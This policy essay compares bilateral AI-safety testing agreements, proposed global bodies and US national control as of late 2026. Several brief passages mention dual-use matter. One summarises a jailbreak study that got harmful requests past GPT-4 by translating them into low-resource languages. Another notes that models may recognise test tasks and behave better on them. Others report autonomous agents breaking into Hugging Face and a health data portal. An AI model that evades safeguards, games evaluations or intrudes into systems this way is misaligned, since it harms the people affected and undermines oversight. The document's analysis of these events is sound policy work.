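Political scientists use two ideas that seem to support small agreements. One is minilateralism, cooperation among the smallest group of states able to solve a problem. Moisés Naím, a Venezuelan writer and former trade minister, popularised the term in a 2009 article in *Foreign Policy*. He argued that talks among nearly 200 states kept failing and that negotiators should invite only as many countries as they needed to have the largest effect, which for climate change meant about twenty big emitters.

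Hague's examples follow the same logic. He said the United States accounted for 82% of the objects launched into space in the previous year and China for 8%, so a deal between them on debris would cover 90% of launches. He also said nine countries have roughly two-thirds of the world's thousand or so DNA synthesis companies. These countries could agree on screening rules to stop the companies from accidentally supplying terrorists.

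The AI memoranda fit this theory badly. A minilateral group has to include the states that can solve the problem, which for frontier AI means the United States and probably China. Australia, Canada, Norway and the UK could agree on everything without affecting most frontier development. Hague did not use AI safety agreements as an example of plurilateral cooperation. He thought a treaty on AI would be "virtually impossible" to enforce, because nobody could count AI programmes the way inspectors count warheads, and he preferred to build shared norms.

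Minilateralism is a stronger defence of two-country agreements when the problem is narrower. If the aim is only to work out how to test whether a model can help someone make a weapon, a few capable institutes could make real progress without China, provided developers give them access to the models.

The other idea, experimentalist governance, fits much better. Charles Sabel, a law professor at Columbia, and David Victor, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, applied it to climate policy in *Fixing the Climate* (2022). They observe that governments often do not know at the outset which solutions will work, so a detailed global treaty would fix the wrong rules in place. They propose that governments instead agree on a broad goal and let small groups try ways of reaching it. The groups report their results, others review them, and everyone revises the methods and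 sometimes the goal. Solutions that work then spread, and governments can turn them into general rules once they know what to require.

Sabel and Victor's main success story is the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. Technical committees that included industry experts reviewed the uses of ozone-destroying chemicals one by one. Governments could then tighten the limits where a substitute worked, or grant exemptions and keep looking where none did yet.

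For AI, this would mean that Britain and Canada each test the same model for hacking ability, using different methods, and compare results. They would publish the more reliable method, and Australia or Japan would try it on another model and report where it failed. Nobody in 2026 knew the best way to test an advanced AI system, so it made sense to try several before writing one into law. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, took a similar view at the November meeting. Libnanews reports that she wanted countries to share more about how they assess risk but said that they could monitor models in different ways.

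Experimentalism needs two things that the memoranda do not supply. Participants must report their results, including failures, so that others can learn from them. Australia and Canada may share findings with each other without telling anyone else. Sabel and Victor also stress the need for a background threat of a worse outcome for those who refuse to take part, and a non-binding agreement contains no such threat.

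The Paris declaration would help with reporting. Its signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing protocols and stress-test results. The first list of signatories included Canada and Norway but not Britain or Australia, and Libnanews notes that the French announcement included no timetable or sanctions. If the repository opens and institutes use it, the experimentalist defence of the memoranda will be much stronger than it would be with the memoranda alone.

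Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) argue that substantive cooperation on AI is hard because of competition between states, dysfunctional international institutions and disagreement over priorities. They conclude that governments should strengthen the existing "regime complex", a loose set of overlapping institutions with no single body in charge. Their conclusion supports working with several bodies at once, but it supports a new memorandum only if the signatories use it to coordinate existing institutions.

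### The September meeting and the technology stability board

Small agreements can lead to shared rules only if someone builds on them, as Canada tried to do in September 2026. CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026) quotes Carney as saying that "ultimately, a technology stability board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board would make sense. The same week, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that Europe wanted to "team up" with Canada, the UK and others on model evaluation, verification and early warning.

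Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, convened a meeting of G20 ministers on AI safety on Friday 18 September, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. The following Tuesday he discussed the board with his G7 counterparts. The G20 meeting does not seem to have produced a public statement or an agreed plan. When journalists asked on 23 September whether Canada was leading the effort, Solomon pointed to domestic legislation and said Canada was advocating "alongside our partners", according to Karadeglija (2026) in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*.

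The Financial Stability Board is a good model for people who see two-country agreements as first steps, because it grew out of a smaller body. The G7 countries set up the Financial Stability Forum in 1999. In 2009, after the financial crisis, the G20 turned it into the present board and brought in large emerging economies such as China, India and Brazil. The board is not based on a treaty, and its recommendations do not bind its members.

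The financial board does not inspect banks, which remains the job of national supervisors. Solomon's AI version would go further. According to Narcity, he said the board would evaluate models before release to make sure they were "aligned" with what they were supposed to do. An international testing body would need staff, computing power and access to unreleased American models, whereas a board like the financial one would need only a small secretariat and institutes willing to talk to each other. The bilateral agreements prepare governments fairly well for that kind of board, but hardly at all for an international testing body.

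EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026) reports that Carney again called for coordinated oversight at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 18 November, a day after he met Xi Jinping. The Canadian account of the meeting with Xi included no mechanism or timetable. On 3 December Solomon said that Canada wanted to "set something up very quickly", but Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026) reports that he did not directly answer when reporters asked whether the global safety board was confirmed or still theoretical.

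Eleven weeks is too short a time to call the proposal a failure, since the financial forum took ten years and a crisis to become a board. But as of early December 2026, supporters of the first-step view could not point to a wider AI body that had grown out of the two-country agreements.

### The charge that these are clubs

The case for starting with two-country agreements depends on later entrants being able to join on equal terms. If they cannot, the early signatories are writing rules for everyone else. Four of the five agreements are between Five Eyes countries, which invites that suspicion. A third government also cannot simply join a two-country memorandum but has to negotiate its own. A newcomer bargaining with Britain's institute in 2027 would have little to offer in return.

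Neither Kendall nor Hague answered this charge directly, though Hague came closest when he said that agreements among a few countries could help set norms as a technology spreads to others. The joint declarations address it more fully. The Call for Control and the Paris declaration were both open to new endorsements when published, and Bahrain was among the first to sign the Paris text. The Call for Control also says that countries in every region should have access to scientific expertise and trusted means of evaluation. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, wants middle-sized nations to have more say in the global response to AI, according to Information Age's *Albanese backs global push for tighter AI safeguards*, and a smaller or poorer country could make the same demand of Australia.

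A government that endorses a declaration is still far from being an equal member. It gets no seconded engineers, no test results from unreleased models, and no say in tests that others have already designed. A published template that any government could sign would be a more convincing offer if it came with a promise to revise the tests when newcomers found fault with them. The US–UK memorandum of 2024 might have served as a template, but its text is unpublished, so nobody outside the two governments can copy it.

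Openness also conflicts with the argument from secrecy. If states can share sensitive findings only with those they trust, some states will never receive them, however many declarations they sign. Supporters can reply that testing methods should be open to everyone and only dangerous results withheld, which is roughly the line the Paris signatories drew. That seems reasonable, but some states would still be at a disadvantage. Kenya, which belongs to the Network but has signed none of the five agreements, could have all the published methods and still learn about a dangerous model later than Canada.

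## The case that separate agreements weaken shared standards

Kenya's disadvantage is part of a wider complaint. Critics argue that many small agreements, each harmless alone, can leave the world with worse standards than one common arrangement would. The complaint includes five claims about how this happens, and readers can accept some and reject others. Most of these critics were writing about international law or AI governance in general, so each claim needs checking against what governments signed.

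### Institutes adopt different tests

Two competent institutes can test the same model and reach opposite verdicts. Suppose a model succeeds at a certain kind of hacking task in one attempt out of five. One institute allows a single attempt at each task, while another allows ten and counts the task as solved if any of them works. Over a hundred such tasks, the first institute would report a success rate of about 20%. The second would report about 89%, because the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.8 to the power of ten, or roughly 11% (assuming that one attempt does not affect the next). If both governments treat 50% as the danger line, only the second institute's government would classify the model as dangerous.

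Both methods are defensible, because testing with one attempt approximates how a casual user behaves and testing with ten approximates how a patient attacker does. But the developer can quote the lower figure while its critics quote the higher one, and a minister in a third country may not know why they differ.

Different tests do harm only if nobody can convert one result into the other. Conversion is easy when two institutes differ only in how many attempts they give the model, provided both publish that number and the success rate per attempt. It is much harder when they set different tasks, give the model different tools, or put different amounts of effort into getting its best performance.

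The Network's founders agreed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to build "complementarity and interoperability" between their technical work, according to the UK government, but did not ask for identical tests.

The claim also requires the agreements to cause the differences between tests. Institutes with different budgets and national concerns would have developed different tests without any agreements. A memorandum could widen the differences if two partners jointly developed a method and then refused to change it for everyone else. That is plausible because engineers dislike rewriting software that works, but only measurements of real tests could show whether it has happened.

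### Forty-five agreements or one

Suppose the Network's ten members all want to test models for hacking ability and, in the worst case, every pair negotiates its own protocol, a written procedure that fixes the tasks, the number of attempts and the pass mark. Ten members form 45 pairs, so there would be 45 protocols. For n members, the number is n(n−1)/2.

A developer that wanted a result under every protocol would need 45 tests. If each took three days and they ran one after another, testing would last 135 days, compared with three days under a single shared protocol. Anyone who wanted to check whether passes under different protocols meant the same thing would have to compare 990 pairs of protocols (the same formula with n = 45).

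This comparison overstates the problem because it assumes that each pair drafts its agreement independently. If all 45 pairs copy one template, the institutes all use the same test and have no differences to reconcile. In a middle case, each institute brings its own test to all nine of its agreements.

| | One shared protocol | 45 agreements copying one template | 45 agreements, one test per institute | 45 agreements, one test per pair |
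|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Documents** | 1 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| **Different tests** | 1 | 1 | 10 | 45 |
| **Pairs of tests to compare** | 0 | 0 | 45 | 990 |
| **New agreements if an eleventh member joins everyone** | 1 accession | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Most of the technical burden comes from the number of different tests. The number of agreements adds mainly paperwork, but that paperwork can delay changes to the tests. If testers discover that models have learned to recognise a task and behave better on it, the users of a shared protocol can replace the task with one decision. Forty-five pairs with copied protocols would each have to amend their own, and old and new versions would both be in use until the last pair finished. Governments could avoid this by having each agreement refer to the current version of common guidance instead of copying it.

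Four of the five main agreements are between Network members, as is Canada's memorandum with South Korea, so together they cover only five of the 45 pairs. None of the published texts contains a test protocol. Canada's habit of reusing its clauses makes a shared template more likely, although two pairs of institutes could sign the same list of topics and then do quite different work under it.

### Developers repeat tests or choose the easiest tester

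Critics worry that developers will have to repeat the same work for several institutes, and also that they will choose the most lenient institute, a practice known as forum shopping. These worries conflict, because developers repeat work when they must satisfy every institute but can shop around only when satisfying one is enough.

Repeated testing burdens a developer's staff, who have to set up secure access and answer the testers' questions, often in the short time between finishing a model and releasing it. The Norwegian government's *Expectations for the Hiroshima AI Process*, a speech mainly about online fraud, describes businesses' concern about fragmented national requirements as "genuine". But the speech was about global platforms, which have to obey national laws, whereas a developer that gives an institute access voluntarily can turn down the next request.

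Repeated testing would therefore become a serious burden on developers only if law or commercial pressure made them accept every test. Otherwise, the burden falls on the institutes that developers turn away, probably the smaller ones. Some repetition is also worthwhile, since a second team may catch the first team's mistakes.

Forum shopping happens only when a favourable result is worth something. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, banks that packaged mortgages into securities chose which rating agencies to pay. They wanted high ratings because many investors could buy only highly rated securities, so an agency that was too strict could lose business to a more lenient one.

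As of December 2026, a good result from an AI institute did little more for a developer than improve its reputation, since it was not a licence to sell anything. But institutes do have one reason to be lenient, because they depend on developers for access. An institute that publishes harsh findings may fear losing access to the next model to a friendlier institute. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, warned in general terms on 16 September that "the world cannot afford a race to the bottom on AI safety".

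Mutual recognition would end repeated testing but could make forum shopping worse. If ten governments agreed to accept each other's results without first agreeing on a minimum standard, a developer could take its model to the most lenient institute and use the result in all ten countries. Governments that want mutual recognition therefore need common standards first, which is a good reason not to negotiate recognition one pair at a time.

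### Powerful states bargain with weaker ones separately

The international lawyer Eyal Benvenisti and the political scientist George Downs argued in *The Empire's New Clothes* (2007) that fragmentation often serves powerful states, which sometimes encourage it deliberately. They wrote that powerful states prefer many narrow agreements to a few broad ones, favor one-time or infrequent negotiations, and try not to create international officials or courts with independent authority. When weaker states gain influence in one forum, powerful states move the subject to another or create a new one.

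These tactics work because weak states have most influence when they act together. A country that cares about medicine prices can support one that cares about farm exports, and expect support in return, but only if both subjects are negotiated in the same forum. Separate agreements on each subject prevent such trades. Powerful states also have enough diplomats to follow every forum and can abandon one with little loss. The resulting confusion looks accidental, so nobody is blamed for it.

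Investment law shows how separate bargaining can undo a common position. In 1974 developing countries used their majority in the UN General Assembly to reject the rule that a government must pay full compensation when it nationalises foreign property. Many of the same countries later accepted that rule in bilateral investment treaties. Andrew Guzman, an American law professor, explained in a 1998 article that developing countries as a group gained by refusing the rule, but any one of them could attract investment away from the others by accepting it.

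Access to frontier models could produce the same competition. SecurityWeek reported that in June 2026 the Trump administration prevented foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest and most powerful models. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, criticised the directive at that month's G7 summit. On 17 June he said he expected progress within weeks on wider access to leading American models, according to Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. A government whose citizens are shut out has reason to seek an exemption before its neighbours get one, and might make concessions on testing or trade to get it.

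The US suspended its technology deal with Britain in 2025 to seek trade concessions, which fits the theory well. The 2026 agreements do not fit it well, because neither Australia nor Canada can coerce the other, and Britain's advantage over its partners is mostly expertise that they want. Middle powers that sign with each other may even be forming the kind of coalition that Benvenisti and Downs thought fragmentation prevented.

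Bargaining together would help weaker states only if they had something to offer and could resist separate deals. A group that included the European Union could offer or withhold access to a large market. Australia, Canada and Norway would have much less to bargain with.

### Outsiders get rules they did not shape

Tax treaties, a good precedent for small agreements, also illustrate this complaint. The OECD, whose members were mostly rich countries, wrote the model that governments copied most. That model tends to favour the country where an investor lives over the country where the investor earns the money, so it suits countries that invest abroad. In 1980 the United Nations published a model more favourable to poorer countries, but by then the OECD's text was the usual starting point.

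Something similar could happen with AI tests. If developers design their safeguards to pass British and American tests, other countries will get models built to those tests even if they never agreed to them. A state outside the group might have asked for different tests. Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach looked for this kind of gap in safeguards in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023). They translated harmful requests into languages with relatively little text online, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. When they tried several of these languages for each request, GPT-4 complied with 79% of the requests, whereas the English versions almost never worked.

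GPT-4 is long out of date, and later models may not share this weakness, but the result still shows that an English-only test can miss such problems. Researchers at an American university ran the experiment, so a test can cover other languages without a Zulu-speaking government taking part in the negotiations, if its designers think to include those languages.

The Elders, a group of former leaders that Nelson Mandela founded, have called for a "more inclusive global dialogue" on AI governance. They oppose treating AI as a race between "a handful of countries or companies". Inclusion matters for fairness even where it does not improve the tests, because people in countries that had no part in setting the rules also bear the risks of these models.

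But the complaint also depends on the small group's methods becoming hard for outsiders to avoid, which had not clearly happened by December 2026, and on a wider forum giving outsiders real influence. A country with a seat at the United Nations but no one who can test a frontier model may be able to object to a protocol without being able to propose a better one.

### No body is responsible for the whole

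Suppose the American centre tells the British institute that a new model can disable hospital computer systems. Confidentiality terms might keep Britain from warning Norway, and Kenya might hear nothing. Every government could have kept its promises, but nobody would have been responsible for making sure that every country at risk was warned.

Someone also needs to keep a full record of serious incidents, notice when two institutes disagree about the same model, and help countries that have no institute. Finnish president Alexander Stubb and Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched their Call for Control partly in response to a serious incident. *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, a Romanian DCNews article based on Politico's coverage, reports that they pointed to the attack by autonomous AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform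 for sharing AI models.

This complaint is harder to dismiss than the other four because it does not depend on bad faith or incompatible tests. Even a complete set of 45 bilateral agreements would leave these jobs undone unless somebody accepted them. But the complaint does not establish that the agreements made matters worse. No international body had these jobs before 2024 either, and abolishing the memoranda would not create such a body.

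The claim also depends on a central body having the powers its responsibilities require. The Network could start an incident register now, but it could not require governments or companies to report to it.

### What centralisation would cost

Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp compared centralised and fragmented AI governance in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), drawing on the history of other international institutions. They expected a central body to have more political authority and to be better at preventing conflicts between rules. They also expected it to save effort, which matters most to poorer countries that cannot staff many separate forums.

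Their first reservation was that large institutions can take years to agree. World Trade Organization members, for example, opened the Doha round of trade talks in 2001 and never completed it. A delay that long would be much worse in AI, where a test can become too easy within months.

They also warned that central institutions can fail to adapt when circumstances change. The five permanent seats on the UN Security Council, for example, still reflect the outcome of the Second World War. An AI body designed around large training runs in a few American data centres might be equally hard to reform if dangerous models became cheap to build.

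Institutes that use a common test can also all miss the same danger. Suppose a test has a one-in-five chance of missing a particular danger. If all ten institutes use it, there is a one-in-five chance that they all miss it. If two institutes use different tests that are equally good and fail independently, the chance that both miss it is one in 25. Real tests share many weaknesses, so the benefit would be smaller, but it is still a reason to want more than one test. A shared standard could keep this benefit if it fixed how institutes report results and left them some freedom over the tasks.

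A body may also have to accept weak terms to win wide membership. Nearly every state joined the Paris climate agreement of 2015, which lets each government choose its own target for cutting emissions. An AI agreement that had to satisfy both the United States and China might require less than Australia and Canada could easily agree on between themselves.

Cihon, Maas and Kemp thought forum shopping could help as well as harm. The landmine ban is a good example of the benefits. After talks under the UN convention on conventional weapons failed to produce a ban, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate one elsewhere, and 122 signed the treaty in Ottawa in December 1997. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, but the other governments would have had no ban if they had relied on the slow central forum.

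"Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised? Design Lessons from History" concludes that the design of a central body matters more than centralisation itself. A well-designed body with a coherent set of tasks could do better than a fragmented system, but locking in a bad one could be worse than having none. If this is right, critics of the memoranda need to describe the institution they would prefer.

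### The Call for Control and other proposed remedies

The leaders who endorsed the Call for Control on 21 September 2026 gave at least an outline. The full text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three demands:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by qualified people who have enough access to judge the risks.
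- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They should also ensure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that can set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when models pass certain levels of capability.

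The demands match the complaints fairly closely. Common standards would reduce incompatible tests, regional access would help outsiders, and an institution could take overall responsibility. The demand on companies is less satisfactory because a company cannot make testing mandatory for its competitors, so governments would have to do that. The leaders also did not explain who would decide which evaluators are qualified, so a developer could still choose a lenient one.

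As Hindustan Times noted, the Call did not set the capability thresholds or create a new UN agency. Governments would have to negotiate both.

Even the two leaders behind the Call were flexible about the form of the institution. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends inspectors to check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Stubb also preferred a body like the agency, within the UN, but according to DCNews he wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because of its UN connection. Støre hoped the G7 and Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 would take up the idea, because those groups are more focused than the UN.

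The comparison with nuclear inspection is limited because inspectors can weigh uranium and seal a container, whereas someone can copy a model's files without changing the original. An AI agency would probably have to inspect data centres or rely on companies and their governments to grant access.

News reports have been inconsistent about who signed. DCNews counted 22 states, but the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) gives the figure at launch as 22 leaders from 20 countries. The difference arises because both Finland's president and its prime minister signed, as did Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. The other countries on the Finnish presidency's list of 21 September were:

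- **Europe:** Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain
- **Africa:** Kenya and South Africa
- **Asia, the Middle East and Türkiye:** Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates
- **Elsewhere:** Australia and Canada

France was not on that list, and Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* also described it as a non-signatory. It could be mistaken for a signatory because Macron launched his own declaration in November, which mentioned the Call with approval. Britain, the United States and China were also not on the list in September. Australia, Canada and Norway were on it despite their bilateral agreements, so their leaders evidently saw no need to choose between the two approaches.

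Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu* reports that by late October Støre and Stubb had held an online meeting with leaders from 31 countries, and that Romania's foreign minister took part. Attending the meeting did not mean endorsing the text. Experts from interested countries were to discuss possible international mechanisms next.

Guterres welcomed the Call the day it launched and repeated its request that UN members explore a new institution. He also invited safety institutes and AI companies to work with the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which had just released its first thematic brief. About 400 scientists followed with a letter on 13 October. Their signatures are good evidence of how seriously experts take the risks, but weaker evidence about which institution could manage them.

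The Paris declaration of 9 November took up the request for common standards. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the participants committed to agreeing on a single way to test frontier models and manage their risks, which would adapt what already exists and rely on shared technical standards. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral also signed. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thought the text was too weak. The criticism is fair, but it applies equally to the bilateral agreements.

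A framework convention would be firmer. Governments would sign a short treaty on aims and procedures, then add detailed protocols as they reached agreement, as they did to protect the ozone layer with a convention in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol in 1987. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a paper from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, proposes this for AI. It argues mainly that dangerous AI systems can cause harm across borders, so a government may need other governments' help to protect its citizens. Such a treaty could give someone overall responsibility without fixing every test in advance, although states that disliked a protocol could refuse to join it.

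AlgorithmWatch, a German civil rights organisation, opposes spending time on a worldwide agreement. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, said negotiations would take years while companies carried on as before, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. In his view, governments are losing control of companies, not of a technology. He wanted the EU and the United States to enforce their existing laws, including those against hacking, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions.

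Spielkamp's proposal would be faster than a treaty, and it would give developers a strong reason to prevent incidents. But it depends on prosecutors in Brussels, Washington and other capitals being willing to act. Countries without jurisdiction over the big developers would have no more say than they do under the bilateral agreements.

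## The case for national control and selective deals

Most of the leading developers outside China are American, so a global AI regulator would have little power over them without American consent, which the Trump administration refuses to give. The administration prefers to control American models at home and to cooperate abroad through agreements that it can fit to each partner and leave when they stop serving American interests.

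### What the administration argues

Donald Trump put this position to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026. He called proposals for international oversight of AI a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*) and said he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution". He insisted that the United States would not join global regulation of AI, according to The Standard's *Trump beats 'America first' drum at UN as allies tread carefully*.

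Much of the speech was about sovereignty in general. Trump rejected global taxes and the idea of a global government (Qazinform, *Trump threatens Iran, pushes ‘Super Intelligence’ and challenges UN in sweeping address*, 2026) and urged countries to leave the International Criminal Court (Kelemen, *Trump lays out his agenda as middle powers call for more cooperation*, 2026). A better-designed global AI regulator would probably not have won him over, since he objects to global governing bodies as a class.

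The Trump administration had explained more of its reasoning earlier. Vice-President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration complained that bodies such as the UN and the OECD had promoted burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies had tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It also supported cooperation among like-minded countries. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies.

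The worry that global oversight would slow innovation applies only to a regulator with the power to hold up releases. If a developer needed such a body's approval for each release, and approval took four months, its customers would get every model four months late. A body that only compared test methods or collected incident reports would not delay releases. The administration also accepts delay when it makes the decision itself. Roytburg notes that it stalled the release of Anthropic's Mythos model.

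A more specific concern is that a global regulator would give rivals influence. China would expect a seat on it, and Chinese officials could press for tests that suit Chinese developers. If the regulator inspected unreleased models, its staff would also learn things about American systems that the Chinese government would like to know. But if the United States stayed away, other countries would draft the rules without it. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization three days after the White House published the Action Plan.

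A global rule would also restrict the leading country most. A cap on the size of training runs would immediately limit American companies but would not immediately affect a country with no company near the cap. However, a limit can also preserve a lead by holding back followers. In 1963 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, defended the treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere partly by arguing that it would slow Soviet progress. The United States could detect such tests from a distance, but nobody can reliably detect a secret training run from abroad. The administration's caution about binding limits is therefore more reasonable than its rhetoric about globalists.

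### Deals with allies

The administration signed three technology agreements in the autumn of 2025, with Britain in September and with Japan and South Korea on consecutive days in late October. All three are non-binding and cover several technologies. Each provides for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American testing body, to work with the partner's institute on measurement and standards. The administration signed the two October agreements a few weeks after it rejected global governance in September.

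The institutes are a small part of these deals. The Japanese and Korean texts also cover fields such as quantum technology, biotechnology and space, and they promote exports of AI systems. The Action Plan explains that the administration wants allies to buy American chips, models and software as a package so that they do not build on Chinese ones.

Political scientists call this pattern hub and spoke because each partner has an agreement with Washington, but none of these agreements connects the partners to each other. Washington built its alliances in Asia in much the same way after the Second World War. Victor Cha, a political scientist at Georgetown University, argued in a 2010 article that it chose separate treaties to gain more control over South Korea and Taiwan, whose leaders might otherwise have dragged it into a war. With AI, Washington would learn how all three partner institutes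 test models, while Japan would have to ask Britain or South Korea separately.

The United States can also end one of these deals without disrupting the others. But a partner may reasonably hesitate to build a joint testing programme around an agreement that Washington could suspend over a trade dispute, as it did with Britain's.

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 as a group arrangement, so the administration is not committed to dealing with countries one at a time. Pax Silica's members aim to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and chip manufacturing to energy and data centres. Australia has minerals, Japan makes specialised materials for chips, and South Korea makes memory chips. The obvious worry is China, which restricted rare earth exports twice in 2025.

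Pax Silica gives Washington influence over who gets computing power, which may matter more to some partners than anything the institutes do. Its members do not agree to test models or to slow their release. The initiative could make advanced AI easier to build safely, but only in the sense that friendly countries would supply the parts.

### The dialogue with China

The administration has also been willing to discuss AI risks with China, its main rival. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed on new talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Former officials told Chow that the talks could give Washington useful insight into Chinese advances and vulnerabilities, a reason for dialogue that even a committed nationalist could accept.

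China and the United States held their first AI dialogue in September, during trade talks in New York. CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* reports that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led it. China's commerce ministry placed the session under the bilateral trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That gives AI safety a regular place in high-level meetings, but a tariff dispute could interrupt the dialogue.

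On 25 September, after Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington, the White House announced a standing dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts. The accounts match closely, except that the Americans wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and expected the next exchange "by November", while the Chinese wrote "AI" and "in November".

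Neither leader presented this as a step towards regulation. Before the summit, Trump said that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

Bessent described a more practical aim on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is close to what the institutes promise in their memoranda, except that the partner is China.

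Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This would go further than the November 2024 understanding between Joe Biden and Xi that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

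China's account was narrower. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned human control of AI but no specific limits on military systems. Bessent left open whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole, a question the article also raises. If only the operation needed approval, one signature could authorise thousands of decisions by machines. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither government had explained how the understanding would work as of 28 November.

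It is unclear whether the separate exchange due in November took place. The Shenzhen summit does not seem to have counted as that exchange, because five days later Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as planned for that month. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the governments had confirmed 27 November as the date. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the session had happened or what it had produced. They may have met privately, but the only public result from November was the disputed one from the summit.

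### What an incident channel needs

The channel also seems to have been unfinished, because on 10 November Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish.

Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese hospital's network during a test. The company has to notice the break-in and tell the US government. Officials there must decide that it is serious enough to report to Beijing, where someone must receive the message, understand it and believe it.

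Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first have to require its big AI developers to report serious incidents to their own government. The two governments would also need to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. An administration that wants few rules for developers would therefore still need a reporting requirement to make its hotline useful.

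The hardest part may be convincing the other government that an intrusion was not deliberate. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an article in which the researcher Christopher LaRoche pointed out that it is unclear how either government would do this. A government that had ordered an attack would also call it an accident, so the caller would probably need to supply evidence, such as the agent's activity logs. The company might not want China to see those logs.

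Cold War governments had a similar problem. The United States and the Soviet Union created their hotline in 1963 through a memorandum of understanding, but they didn't agree on which nuclear accidents each had to report to the other until 1971. Guterres had that period in mind when he called for US–Chinese talks on AI in September 2026, so he and Trump wanted much the same thing on this point.

### A regulator and a testing partnership are different things

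The United States was still listed as a member of the Network in July 2026, ten months after Kratsios's speech to the Security Council. Its membership is consistent with the administration's rejection of any foreign or international body with authority over American developers, because the Network cannot stop an American company from releasing a model. The administration has accepted joint work on measurement, shared testing practice and warnings about incidents.

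It is therefore wrong to describe the United States as opposed to all international work on AI safety, and supporters of the memoranda can reasonably hope for American help with common test methods. But membership is weak evidence of effort, because a government can remain a member while sending junior staff or nobody. The United States reportedly asked developers to withhold models from British testers, which suggests that it will also put technical cooperation second when it wants to examine models first.

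### Risks that cross borders

The main objection to national control is that a model can do harm in countries that have no say over it. VOA's article mentions OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face and one that, according to Australia, breached a government health data portal. Australians did not decide how OpenAI trained or contained that agent.

Economists would call this an externality, a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision. For example, a safeguard might cost American companies $10 billion and prevent $30 billion of expected damage worldwide, including $6 billion in the United States. Requiring it would bring the world a net gain of $20 billion, but a US government that counted only American costs and benefits would expect a net loss of $4 billion and not require it. The gap narrows if foreign customers abandon unsafe American products, but those products can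 also harm people who never bought them.

Defenders of national control reply that the state where a developer is based can act fastest. Its officials can call the company the same day, go to court or block a release, whereas an international body would have to ask that state to act. Roytburg reports that Trump claimed "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, and the Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

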